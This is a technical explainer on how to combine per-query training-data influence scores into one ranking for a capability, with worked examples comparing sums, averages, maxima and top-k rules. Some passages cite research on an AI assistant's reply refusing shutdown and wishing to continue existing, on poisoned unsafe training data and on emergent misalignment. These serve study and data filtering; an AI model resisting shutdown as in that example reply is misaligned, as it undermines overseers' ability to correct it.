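# Combining per-query influence scores into one score for a capability

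## What is an influence score, and why must many be combined?

Training-data attribution is the branch of machine-learning research that traces a model's behaviour back to the documents it learned from. Its basic unit is the influence score, which estimates how much training on one document helped or hurt the model's answer to one query. A query is a test input together with its target answer. Researchers usually want to know which documents give a model a broader capability, such as doing arithmetic or producing insults, and a capability shows itself over many queries. Each document therefore has many scores, which researchers must combine into one number, or one position in a ranking, before they can say which documents matter most. The formula for combining them is called an aggregation rule, and different rules put different documents at the top.

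The idea comes from statistics. Early work concerned outliers in linear regression, where one bad data point can make the fitted line nearly perpendicular to the trend of the others (Hammoudeh and Lowd, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, 2022). In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang applied the technique to neural networks to find out how a model's predictions would change if a given training example had been absent.

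### Leaving one document out

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so as to make its loss on the training documents small. For a language model the loss on a text measures how improbable the model finds the right continuation, so a low loss means a good prediction. To measure the influence of a document d on a query q directly, one trains twice, once on everything and once on everything except d, and compares:

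influence of d on q = (loss on q without d) − (loss on q with d)

If the loss on the query is 1.34 without the document and 1.30 with it, the influence is +0.04. A document is called helpful on a query if it lowers the loss, as here, and harmful if it raises the loss, which gives a negative score. These terms describe only the effect on the loss, so a document from which a model learns to write convincing threats is helpful on a query whose target answer is a threat.

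Nobody measures influence this way for a whole corpus, because n documents require n + 1 training runs. Even that would not be enough, since two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models, and that difference can easily hide the effect of one document. Hammoudeh and Lowd put the number of runs per document on the order of 1/σ², where σ is the acceptable error, so halving the error quadruples the number of runs. Garima, Liu and colleagues point out a problem with the definition itself in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). If the corpus holds two copies of a document, deleting one probably changes nothing, so each copy scores close to zero even when the pair matters a great deal.

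### Gradients, the Hessian and the sign

Estimates replace the second training run with calculus. The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. A training step on d shifts the parameters a small distance against the gradient of the loss on d. The same step changes the loss on q, and for a small step the change is approximately

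(loss on q before) − (loss on q after) ≈ η × ∇L(q) · ∇L(d)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and ∇L(q) and ∇L(d) are the gradients for the query and the document. The dot is their inner product, the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The step on the document lowers the loss on the query when the inner product is positive and raises it when the inner product is negative.

In a toy model with two parameters, suppose the document's gradient is (3, 1) and the query's is (2, −1). Their inner product is 6 − 1 = 5, so a training step of size 0.01 on the document lowers the loss on the query by about 0.05. Garima and colleagues checked this approximation on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Over 100 test images, the predicted and actual changes in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978.

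A single step is not a whole training run, however, and Koh and Liang's formula concerns the point at which training would have ended up. They give d a little extra weight in the average training loss and work out how the best parameters shift. Removing d amounts to changing its weight by −1/n, which leads to

influence of d on q ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

This is the same inner product with a matrix, H⁻¹, in the middle. H is the Hessian of the average training loss, a table of second derivatives that records how sharply the loss curves in each direction around the trained parameters. Removing d hardly moves the parameters in sharply curved directions, because the loss on the other documents would rise quickly, but it moves them far in flat directions. H⁻¹ accounts for this by shrinking the sharply curved directions relative to the flat ones. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance"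 of the other training points to the removal.

The correction can change the sign of a score. Suppose the loss in the toy model has curvature 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. The document's gradient changes from (3, 1) to (0.3, 1), and its inner product with the query's gradient becomes 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so a document that looked helpful now looks harmful. Koh and Liang found a real case in a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the Hessian, every training image of the same digit as the test image was scored as helpful, because pixel values are never negative. Many of those images turned out to be harmful once the Hessian was included.

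The sign of an influence score differs between papers. Koh and Liang's formula has a minus sign because it gives the change in the query's loss as d gains weight, which is negative for a helpful document. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) use the positive form in *Under the Influence* and explain the change of sign in a footnote. In this report, a positive score always means that the document lowers the loss. Terms also differ between papers. Garima and colleagues call helpful examples "proponents" and harmful ones "opponents".

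### The main estimators

The Hessian of a model with p parameters has p² entries, so a language model's Hessian is too large to store or invert. The estimators in use differ mainly in what they substitute for it.

Influence functions in the narrow sense keep the formula above and approximate the Hessian, H. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to language models of up to 52 billion parameters using EK-FAC, which replaces H with small factors for each layer. TracIn, from Garima and colleagues, drops H. It multiplies each plain inner product by the learning rate and adds up the results over copies of the model saved at different points in training.

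*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev et al., 2023) treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters. It compresses the gradients with a random projection, applies a known formula for logistic regression, and averages the results over several trained models. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi et al., 2024) selects fine-tuning data. It starts with a short warm-up run on 5% of the candidates using LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. It then compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers and compares documents with queries by cosine similarity, so the lengths of the gradients don't affect the score. For documents, it replaces the raw gradient with the update that Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, would make.

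Despite their different names, these methods share the same basic parts: a gradient for each training example, some projection or correction of that gradient, and a pairwise comparison with a query. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a software library around these parts and ran it on models of up to 110 billion parameters. The simplest method sets H to the identity matrix, so it measures plain gradient similarity with no correction for curvature.

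The formula with the Hessian assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, which neural networks rarely do. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match real retraining poorly in neural networks, and that they instead approximate a more local effect, roughly that of removing a document while keeping the model's predictions close to what they already were. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that carry a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then looked at which sentences the estimators ranked highest. These were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern or fact.

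Results can be much better under controlled conditions. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) computes influence exactly along a training run, with the initialization and data order fixed, and reports a score of 0.96 on a standard measure of agreement between predicted and actual outcomes, though only for some settings of the training recipe. For ranking documents, the order of the scores matters more than their values. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that TRAK's linear approximation causes substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Too severe a projection can destroy that separation.

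### From one query to a capability

Even a perfect score would describe only one query, and single queries are idiosyncratic. Grosse and colleagues searched for the training passages that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to a shutdown and expresses a wish to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages included one about Anglican bishops in the American colonies and one about an Israeli coalition crisis. These passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passages shared the query's theme instead, and included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer talks with its crew shortly before they part.

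Someone looking for the documents behind a general reluctance to accept shutdown would do better to write fifty differently worded queries and look for documents that score well across them. Varying the wording helps separate documents related to the capability from those that merely match the phrasing of one query. It doesn't remove the effect of features that all the queries share. If all fifty are multiple-choice questions, documents in multiple-choice format may well score highly along with the relevant ones.

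The scores form a table, the influence matrix, with one row for each document and one column for each query. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this layout in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* and call it the "attribution matrix". Other papers use rows for queries and columns for documents. The matrix can be large. Xia and colleagues choose from about 270,000 candidate documents, and one of their benchmarks supplies 285 queries, so a full matrix for that benchmark alone would hold about 77 million scores.

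Getting from the matrix to a usable list takes three choices:

- **How to normalize.** One can use the scores as they stand, divide out the length of each document's gradient, or put all the columns on a common scale.
- **How to combine the columns.** One can add or average a document's scores, take the largest, or turn each column into a ranking and combine the positions.
- **Where to cut the ranking.** *STRIDE* (2026), for example, takes the top 1,000 of 100,000 candidates for each task, while Xia and colleagues take the top 5%.

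If only the top 5% of examples are kept for training, two rules that choose the same examples produce the same training set, even if they rank them differently. The order of operations also matters. Xia and colleagues average a task's query gradients and then rescale the result, which in general gives different scores from rescaling each gradient before averaging.

Researchers can make the second choice without noticing. *Concept Influence* (2026) gives the summed loss over a test set as an example of a behaviour to study. Anyone who adopts that definition gets one score per document without ever seeing a matrix, but has still chosen the sum as the aggregation rule. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) makes the choice explicit by writing the combined score with a general aggregation operator, of which the average is one instance.

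The queries often also fall into groups, or tasks. Xia and colleagues use five queries from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge; three from each of 23 tasks in BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems; and one for each of nine languages in TyDiQA, a question-answering test. The scores are then combined in two steps, first within each task to give the document one score per task, and then across tasks to give its final position. The two steps can use different rules. Xia and colleagues' method, LESS, averages within a task and takes the maximum over tasks.

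The boundary between tasks is a matter of judgement. Dai and colleagues use seven benchmarks to represent five capabilities, with two benchmarks each for coding and mathematics, so "task" could mean a benchmark or a capability. One can also stop before the second step. *Uncovering Intrinsic Capabilities* (2025) measures each training example's influence on a separate set of queries for every capability, and keeps a pool of examples for each. An example goes into the pool of every capability on which its influence is within a set margin of its highest influence on any capability. This avoids using a single number to compare examples across capabilities, but anyone with a fixed training budget must still decide how much of it to give each pool.

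### Selecting documents and removing them

People combine influence scores for two purposes. One is to select the documents in a large collection that are most worth training on for a capability they want, as LESS and the method of Dai and colleagues do. The other is to find and remove the documents responsible for something they do not want.

The words "helpful" and "harmful" can mislead when the goal is to remove a capability. Suppose the queries ask for instructions to make a weapon, and the target answers give those instructions. A document that lowers the loss on these queries makes the model better at giving the instructions, so it counts as helpful. The documents to remove are therefore the helpful ones. If the target answers were refusals, the same documents would probably score as harmful, so readers need to know the target answers to interpret a ranking.

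*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) follows this logic to find a small number of unsafe examples that an adversary has slipped into an otherwise harmless training set. It ranks all examples by their influence on a set of unsafe target samples and deletes those at the top. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) begins with a similar experiment on toxic language. It averages each example's influence over a set of toxic queries, removes the examples with the highest averages and retrains a small language model from scratch. Removing up to a tenth of the training data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. The paper cites this result as a reason to look for a better method than standard influence functions.

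An experiment of that kind is a retraining test, which trains the model again with the chosen documents removed or selected and checks whether the predicted effect occurs. It tests a group of documents together, whereas each influence score describes a single document. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, adding up the scores of related documents tends to underestimate the effect of removing them all. The sums still put groups in roughly the right order, so they may be enough when only a ranking is needed.

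### An example with four documents

A small influence matrix is enough to compare the rules. It has four documents, A to D, and four queries that represent one capability.

| Document | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 | Document gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 9 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 5 |
| C | 6 | −6 | 5 | −5 | 8 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

Each score is the inner product of the document's gradient and the query's gradient, with no Hessian or learning rate. The document gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries. All four query gradients have norm 2 and are mutually orthogonal, meaning the inner product of any two is zero. A small training step on one query therefore leaves the losses on the other three almost unchanged. Each of the four documents will rank first under at least one rule.

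## What does a sum or average measure, and when do opposite effects cancel?

The standard aggregation rule adds up a document's scores, or divides the total by the number of queries to get an average. Both give the same ranking, because every document has the same number of scores. For m queries, with influence measured as an inner product of gradients, the average is

(1/m) × [∇L(q₁) · ∇L(d) + … + ∇L(qₘ) · ∇L(d)]

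The document's gradient appears in every term, so it can move outside the bracket:

(1/m) × [∇L(q₁) + … + ∇L(qₘ)] · ∇L(d)

This leaves the average of the query gradients on the left, and that average is also the gradient of the average loss. A document's average influence is therefore its influence on the average loss. Including the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, doesn't change this result, because the same matrix appears in every term.

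The four-document example confirms this. The query gradients are orthogonal and have length 2, so we can choose coordinates in which they are (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0) and so on. Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Along these four directions, document D's gradient has entries 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so its inner product with the averaged gradient is 2.5, which equals the average of D's four scores, 3, 3, 3 and 1.

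Exact retraining has the same property, since the average of several differences in loss equals the difference between the average losses. Hammoudeh and Lowd call a document's effect on a set of test examples its joint influence. For most estimators, this is the sum of the document's influences on the individual examples, though some estimators are provably not additive. Adding scores over queries is therefore better justified than adding them over documents, which only approximates the effect of removing the documents together.

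The result also holds when the document's gradient is transformed nonlinearly. LESS replaces that gradient with an Adam update, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, is a nonlinear function of the gradient. The update is the same vector for every query, so it factors out of the sum just as the plain gradient does.

### One gradient instead of many

Because of this identity, one averaged query gradient can replace the whole set, so the time needed to compare queries with documents no longer grows with the number of queries. For influence functions, Hammoudeh and Lowd report that each test example, not just the first, takes time on the order of the number of training examples times the number of parameters. With 285 queries, averaging would require that computation once instead of 285 times. The query gradients must still be computed, but this usually takes little time because there are far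 fewer queries than documents.

Averaging early saves less in software that handles queries in batches. Liu and colleagues timed several attribution libraries on 1,024 training sequences and a model with 410 million parameters. With full-size gradients and no Hessian, going from one query to 16 separate queries raised the running time of their own library, dattri-LLM, from 45 to 58 seconds and its memory use from 11 to 31 gigabytes. Bergson's running time rose from 53 to 121 seconds. When the libraries compressed the gradients first, neither slowed down. So for a few dozen queries and compressed gradients, speed is a weak reason to average early.

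Averaging early also makes it impossible to recover the separate scores. A document with an average score of zero could be irrelevant, or it could have large effects in both directions that cancel. Computing maxima, ranks or votes requires the separate scores too.

Libraries tend to keep each query's scores separate unless the user asks otherwise. TRAIS Lab's documentation for dattri, the predecessor of dattri-LLM, specifies an output with one row per training sample and one column per test sample. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate score for each query by default, but lets users combine queries by mean or sum, following the procedure in LESS. Its *Gradient Collection* guide shows how to combine them either while collecting their gradients or later, when scoring. Its *Gradient Preprocessing* guide describes another command, which reduces the query set to one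 vector without ever storing the individual gradients.

### Averaging under cosine influence

Cosine influence divides each inner product by the lengths of both gradients, so "averaging" could mean two things, which give different rankings.

One can compute a cosine for each query and average the results. This scales each query gradient to length 1, so every query has equal weight. One can instead average the raw query gradients and take the cosine between the document's gradient and that average. A query whose gradient is ten times as long as another's then has ten times the weight.

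Suppose two queries have the gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1). Document E points in the direction (1, 0), so its cosines with the two gradients are 1 and 0. Document F points in the direction (0.6, 0.8), so its cosines are 0.6 and 0.8. F has the higher average cosine, 0.7 to E's 0.5. But the averaged gradient is (5, 0.5), which points almost entirely along the first query's gradient. E's cosine with it is 0.995 and F's is 0.68, so E ranks higher by this measure.

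To weight queries equally and still keep the computational saving, one can scale each query gradient to length 1, average the scaled gradients, and compare every document with that single vector. A sample configuration from Quirke and colleagues, for biology questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, turns on both normalization and averaging. An example in the preprocessing guide instead averages the raw query gradients first and normalizes the result when scoring. Both are legitimate, but if a paper reports only "cosine similarity, averaged over queries", readers can't tell which order it used. LESS averages first within a task, so it gives more weight to queries with long gradients.

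Normalizing the averaged gradient a second time doesn't change the ranking, as the Bergson reference notes, because it divides every document's score by the same number. In the four-document example, all query gradients have length 2, so the two kinds of averaging give the same ranking.

### A net effect of zero

The sums in the four-document example are 10 for D, 8 for A, 6 for B and 0 for C. C comes last because its scores of 6 and 5 cancel its scores of −6 and −5. Apart from B's single score of 9, these are the largest effects in the example.

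| Document | Sum | Positive scores only | Negative scores only | Gross effect | Queries 1 and 3 | Queries 2 and 4 | Queries helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 9 | −3 | 12 | 8 | −2 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 11 | −11 | 22 | 11 | −11 | 2 |
| D | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The gross effect is the sum of the scores with their signs ignored. C's gross effect is 22, more than twice D's. Counting only the positive scores moves C from last place to first with 11, ahead of D with 10, B with 9 and A with 8.

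The right ranking depends on what one wants to know. If the aim is a low average loss, zero is the right score for C, because a small training step on it leaves the average unchanged. Someone choosing training data has no reason to want C if the model will receive all four kinds of query equally often and each unit of loss matters equally to them. Counting only C's positive scores would include its improvements on some queries but ignore the offsetting harm to others.

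However, few people care about average loss for its own sake, and a small change can matter more on one query than on another. Suppose each target answer is a single word, and the model gets a query right when it gives that word a probability above one half, which means a loss below about 0.69. Before training, the losses are 0.72, 0.60, 0.73 and 0.62, so the model gets queries 2 and 4 right. A step of size 0.01 on document C changes them to about 0.66, 0.66, 0.68 and 0.67. The average loss is unchanged, but the model now gets all four right. With different starting losses, the same step could just as easily have made the model get two fewer queries right. The sum would be the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how close each query's loss is to the threshold.

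Cancellation also matters when the queries mix several skills. If queries 1 and 3 test addition and queries 2 and 4 test subtraction, C teaches addition at the expense of subtraction. The average correctly measures C's effect on arithmetic as a whole, but that category is too broad to show the opposite effects on the two skills.

*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) examines a handwritten 4 that a classifier mistook for a 2. The most influential training images included six 2s that made the error worse and three 4s that counteracted it. Those 2s presumably help the classifier recognize other 2s, so in a sum over a full test set, their harm to this 4 would cancel part of that benefit. The sum is the right measure of overall performance, but it is useless for explaining this error.

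### Cancellation that helps

Some of the opposite signs in a row are estimation errors, which should cancel. Suppose a document lowers the loss on each of 100 queries by 0.2, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. About 42% of the document's scores will be negative, but their expected sum is 20, with a typical error of only 10. A second document has no effect on any query, so its expected sum is 0, but its errors are twice as large. Counting only positive scores would rank the second document higher, with an expected sum of about 80 compared with 51 for the first, because it keeps the positive errors and discards the negative ones that would have balanced them.

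Errors of this size are realistic for the estimators that need less compute. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared predicted with actual losses over 400 retrained models, separately for each of 50 queries. MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run, reached an average rank correlation of 0.98. The EK-FAC version of influence functions reached 0.26, and TrackStar, which compares compressed and normalized gradients, reached 0.18.

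These correlations describe single queries. Averaged scores should do better if the errors are independent across queries, but they may not be. A poor approximation of the Hessian affects every query's scores in the same way, and averaging over a thousand queries won't remove an error they all share.

A query can also be designed so that unwanted effects cancel. Quirke and colleagues describe a procedure for behaviours that have no single correct answer. The model writes several responses to one prompt, and a second language model rewards each according to how strongly it shows the behaviour. A loss borrowed from reinforcement learning then weights each response by its reward relative to the group's average, so responses with above-average rewards push the combined gradient in the opposite direction from those with below-average rewards. A document that makes all the responses equally more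 probable, perhaps because it shares their format or subject, contributes nothing on balance, whereas an ordinary average over similar queries would keep its effect.

### Queries that pull against each other

C's score is zero because its own positive and negative effects cancel. The query gradients in the example are orthogonal, so none of the queries opposes another, and documents A and D help on all four. When query gradients point in opposing directions, however, the averaged gradient becomes short, which affects every document at once.

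If two queries have gradients (1, 3) and (1, −3), each gradient has length 3.2, but their average is (1, 0), with length 1. A document with gradient (4, 0) scores 4 on both queries and averages 4, while a document with gradient (0, 4) scores 12 and −12 and averages 0. The second components of the query gradients cancel, so only the first component of a document's gradient affects its average score. If the second query's gradient were the opposite of the first's, the averaged gradient would be zero, and so would every document's average score.

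This kind of opposition can arise even when skills don't conflict. At a true minimum of the training loss, the gradients of all the training documents sum to zero. If the queries resemble a random sample of the training data, their average gradient will shrink towards zero as the sample grows, and the ranking will depend increasingly on whatever remains.

A simple check for cancellation is to divide the length of the averaged gradient by the average length of the query gradients. The ratio is 1 when all the gradients point the same way, whatever their lengths. It is 1/√m for m orthogonal gradients of equal length, which is one half in the four-document example. A value well below 1/√m suggests that the query gradients oppose each other and that one average summarizes them poorly. The ratio is worth computing before normalizing the averaged gradient, because normalizing gives a near-zero average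 the same length as a large one.

Positive and negative contributions can also cancel within a document's score on a single query. Liu and colleagues show that, for several estimators, this score is a sum over the document's tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. A document with one helpful and one harmful passage can therefore score zero. The score is also a sum over the layers of the network. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* treats averaging over queries and over layers together, and warns that opposing contributions can cancel in both. That paper uses the term "cancellation effect" for a different problem, in which the gradients of different training examples offset each other on the same weight.

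### What studies do with negative scores

Grosse and colleagues avoided the problem in 2023 by listing the most influential sequences for each query separately, along with crowdworkers' summaries of how the sequences related to the query. This works well for studying a single response, but readers must decide for themselves which documents matter across a set of queries.

Later studies that average over queries usually treat a negative average as a reason to discard an example. For each labelled example in the prompt of a model for tabular data, *TICDA* (2026) averages the example's influence over a set of queries. It interprets a negative average as a prediction that removing the example will lower the mean loss. This interpretation is sound if the estimates are accurate, because it makes no claim about individual queries. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* removes the 30% of training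 samples at the bottom of its ranking, where it expects to find the detrimental ones. Unlike a cutoff at zero, removing a fixed share may discard samples with positive averages or keep some with negative ones.

Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, mostly from texts related to hazardous knowledge, and measured influence on the model's combined performance on a set of biosecurity questions. Their figure marks tokens that improve performance in red and tokens that suppress it in blue. Because the questions are combined first, a token that helped with half of them and hurt equally on the other half would have little colour.

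They then retrained without the most influential 10% of tokens. The evaluation loss rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. This is good evidence that the averaged query finds tokens that matter for the average loss, as it should. It doesn't show whether the effect was even across the questions, or whether some answers improved.

### Keeping the signs apart

The most direct remedy is to report both the sum of a document's positive scores and the sum of its negative scores. Adding the two gives the ordinary sum, and adding their absolute values gives the gross effect. For document C, the sums are 11 and −11, which distinguish it from an irrelevant document.

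Ranking documents by the positive sum alone has serious weaknesses, though. It overrates documents with noisy scores, as the example with 100 queries showed, and tends to favour documents whose scores are generally large. It also needs the full influence matrix, because dropping negative scores is nonlinear and averaging the query gradients cannot reproduce it.

The positive sum is also not clearly better for removing an unwanted capability. It would select C as the first document to delete, but deleting C would be expected to lower the loss on queries 2 and 4, making the model better at half of what it was supposed to forget. The positive sum is useful for listing documents to inspect. Using it to choose which documents to delete is hard to justify without a retraining test, and none of the retraining tests described above used it.

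A count of positive scores is less affected by a few huge scores than a sum or average is. A and D help on all four queries, C on two and B on one, although B's sum is well above C's. But the count gives a score of 0.001 the same weight as a score of 9, and the signs of tiny scores are the least reliable. Counting also needs many queries. If signs were random and independent, one document in 16 would have positive scores on all four queries, or about 6,250 in a collection of 100,000. With 20 queries, the expected number of documents with all positive scores falls to about 0.1, though there would be more false alarms in practice because real queries resemble each other.

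Splitting the queries into groups is usually the better choice when there is a sensible way to do it. Within each group the average is still linear, so two groups need only two averaged gradients. One can split the queries by skill, such as addition and subtraction, or by whether the model answered them correctly. With the starting losses given earlier, the model got queries 1 and 3 wrong and queries 2 and 4 right. C scores 11 on the failures and −11 on the successes, so it may repair errors but puts answers that are already correct at risk. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* goes further in its alternatives to averaging and drops the queries that the model got wrong.

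Whether a split changes much depends on the capability. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) studies models that become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, using questions about everyday advice, persona and worldview, and safety. It removes the most or least influential examples and retrains with 12 combinations of starting seed and data order. A query built from half of the evaluation questions worked similarly to one built from all of them, and queries of one type transferred reasonably well to the others. These results would be surprising if the question types had strongly opposed effects, so averaging over them probably loses little here.

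*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found larger differences in a study of refusals. It ranked 200 training examples by influence under different sets of prompts. The rankings from two harmful-only prompt sets had a rank correlation of 0.86 with each other, but 0.63 to 0.72 with the ranking from a set that mixed harmful and harmless prompts. The mixed set was much better at separating training examples that refuse harmful requests from those that comply with harmless ones. The gap between the two groups' average scores was 0.72 standard deviations with the mixed set and 0.08 to 0.25 with the harmful-only sets. Removing the harmless prompts to measure refusal more cleanly would have lost most of that gap.

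## When should a strong effect on one query be enough?

In the four-document example, document B ranks third by sum. It has the largest score in the table, 9 on query 1, but scores −1 on each of the other three. Ranking documents by their highest score instead puts B first with 9, followed by C with 6, D with 3 and A with 2. D and A, which help on all four queries and rank highest by sum, come last because neither helps much on any one query. Taking the maximum favours specialists like B because weak or negative scores on other queries don't lower a document's combined score.

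### The case for specialists

A capability may depend on different documents for different queries. Suppose 100 queries each ask for the length of a different river, and one document per river gives the answer. Each of those documents scores 9 on its own query and 0 on the other 99, so its average is 0.09. A quiz about something else, which only teaches the model to answer with a number, might score 0.1 on every query. Its average is then higher than that of all 100 river documents, and if the collection holds enough such quizzes, a selection by average will contain no river lengths. If each document is scored by its maximum instead, the river documents score 9 and the quiz scores 0.1.

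The average ranks single documents correctly here, since one quiz does lower the average loss slightly more than one river document. But adding up the scores of many documents is misleading. A hundred quizzes mostly repeat one lesson, while each of a hundred river documents teaches a different fact, so the quizzes' combined effect will fall well short of the 10 per query that their scores add up to.

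Documents that strongly affect only one query also matter for removing a capability. Someone who wants a model to be unable to answer any of 100 dangerous questions has to find the documents behind each answer. Deleting only the documents that teach the format would leave the knowledge in place.

### Averaging within a task, then taking the maximum

LESS averages the query gradients within each task, then takes the maximum over tasks rather than over single queries. Xia and colleagues want documents that can improve performance on "any one of the validation subtasks". Averaging within a task cancels some of the estimation errors and quirks of wording, and taking the maximum lets a document score highly even if it is useful for only one task.

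The balance between averaging and taking the maximum depends on how many queries each task has. TyDiQA has one query per language, so LESS takes a plain maximum over nine queries. For MMLU, it takes the maximum over 57 averages of five queries each. When Dai and colleagues applied the rule to seven benchmarks at once, they treated each whole benchmark as a task. A document that helps with only one MMLU subject can score highly under LESS's grouping, but under theirs its effect on that subject is averaged with its effects on all the others.

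How queries are grouped into tasks can move a document from first place to last. Under the earlier split into addition (queries 1 and 3) and subtraction (queries 2 and 4), C averages 5.5 on one task and −5.5 on the other. With plain inner products in place of LESS's cosines, C comes first with 5.5, ahead of B with 4, D with 3 and A with 2. But if the tasks are instead queries 1 and 2 and queries 3 and 4, C averages 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0 on the first and 0 on the second, and comes last.

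### Harm and noise

B would still rank first under the maximum even if its three scores of −1 were −100. This is a serious defect when selecting training data, because training on B changes the model's answers to all four queries. A partial remedy is to exclude any document whose worst score falls below a floor. A floor of −2 would exclude C and keep B. But this test also depends on a single extreme score, so noise can make it exclude good documents as easily as it can make the maximum admit bad ones.

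Noise is the other main objection to using the maximum. If a document has no effect on any query and its scores are independent errors from a standard normal distribution, its highest score is expected to be about 1.54 for 10 queries, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The typical error of its average falls from 0.32 to 0.10 to 0.03. Adding queries therefore makes the average more reliable but makes the maximum more likely to reflect a large error.

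This raises the maxima most for documents with noisier scores, which distorts the ranking. If every document's scores were equally noisy, all the maxima would rise by similar amounts and the damage would be limited. In the earlier example, one document lowers the loss on each of 100 queries by 0.2, with errors of standard deviation 1, and the other has no effect but errors twice as large. Their expected maxima are about 2.7 and 5.0, so the useless document almost always ranks higher by maximum. By average, the useful one ranks higher about four times in five.

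Even with equal noise, the maximum is a good rule only for finding documents that have a strong effect on one query. Suppose nearly all the candidates are irrelevant, their scores on 100 queries are standard normal errors, and we keep the top 5%. The table gives the true effect a document needs for roughly a 50% chance of selection.

| Type of document | Effect needed under the average | Effect needed under the maximum |
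|---|---|---|
| Helps on one query only | 16.4 | 3.3 |
| Helps equally on all 100 queries | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The maximum can detect a document that affects only one query when the effect is one-fifth as strong as the average would require. But it can detect a document with a broad effect only when that effect is five times as strong as the average would require. The choice between them therefore depends partly on whether you expect the capability to consist of many separate facts or one general skill.

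### Rules between the average and the maximum

A simple compromise is to average each document's k highest scores. With k = 1 this is the maximum, and with k equal to the number of queries it is the ordinary average. In the example, each step changes the ranking:

| Document | Average | Mean of top 3 | Mean of top 2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 9 |
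| C | 0 | 2 | 5.5 | 6 |
| D | 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

C comes first when k = 2 because it helps on exactly two queries. Harm affects a document's score only once k exceeds the number of queries on which the document helps. Noise still affects the mean of the top k scores, though less than it affects the maximum. With 100 queries and standard normal errors, the expected mean of the top five scores is about 2.0.

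*DeGMatch* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a top-k mean to select long worked solutions for training models to reason. It represents the target capability with 50 reference problems. Each candidate's score is the mean of its five highest cosines with those references, multiplied by the length of the part of its gradient that lies in the space spanned by the reference gradients. The method averaged 60.7 over eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.0 for GIST, which Lee and colleagues describe as using the maximum cosine. They used five references in the mean in all their experiments, and the two methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show whether five is better than one.

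Their diagnostics suggest a more basic requirement that different queries produce different scores. They replaced the references for one competition with solutions from outside the candidate pool, matched only for length and the model's loss. The rankings from the original and replacement references, both based on the top five cosines, had a correlation of 0.86. When they subtracted the candidates' average gradient and removed the 50 directions in which the gradients varied most, the correlation fell to 0.28. Before that correction, a candidate's best matches mostly reflected broad properties such as length, so no choice of k would have made them evidence of a particular skill.

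The log-mean-exponential moves smoothly between the same two extremes. For scores s₁ to sₘ and a positive parameter t, it is

(1/t) × log[(1/m) × (exp(t s₁) + … + exp(t sₘ))]

The exponential magnifies high scores before the averaging, and the logarithm returns the result to the original units. As t approaches zero, the formula approaches the average, and as t grows, it approaches the maximum and is never more than log(m)/t below it. At t = 0.1, B scores 2.57, D 2.54, A 2 and C 1.45, so B has moved just above D. At t = 0.5, the ranking already matches the ranking by maximum, with B at 6.3, C at 4.2, D at 2.7 and A at 2.

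For small t, the result is roughly the average plus t/2 times the variance of the document's scores. The variance term adds a bonus for uneven scores, whether the unevenness comes from a real speciality or from noise. In the pair with 100 queries, the useful document scores about 0.2 + 0.5t and the useless one about 2t, so the useless one ranks higher once t exceeds about 0.13. The right value of t also depends on the units of the scores. If every score is multiplied by ten, t must be divided by ten to keep the ranking unchanged, so a value chosen for one estimator can't simply be reused with another.

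### Assigning a document to several capabilities

All these rules discard the information about which query or task made a document score well. The separate pools in *Uncovering Intrinsic Capabilities*, from October 2025, preserve it. The exact condition for an example z to enter the pool for capability c is

(highest influence of z on any capability) − (influence of z on c) ≤ δ

When the tolerance δ is zero, each example enters only the pool for the capability it helps most, unless scores tie exactly. A larger tolerance lets an example with nearly equal scores enter several pools. In the addition and subtraction example, D averages 3 on addition and 2 on subtraction, so it enters only the addition pool when δ = 0 and both pools when δ = 1.

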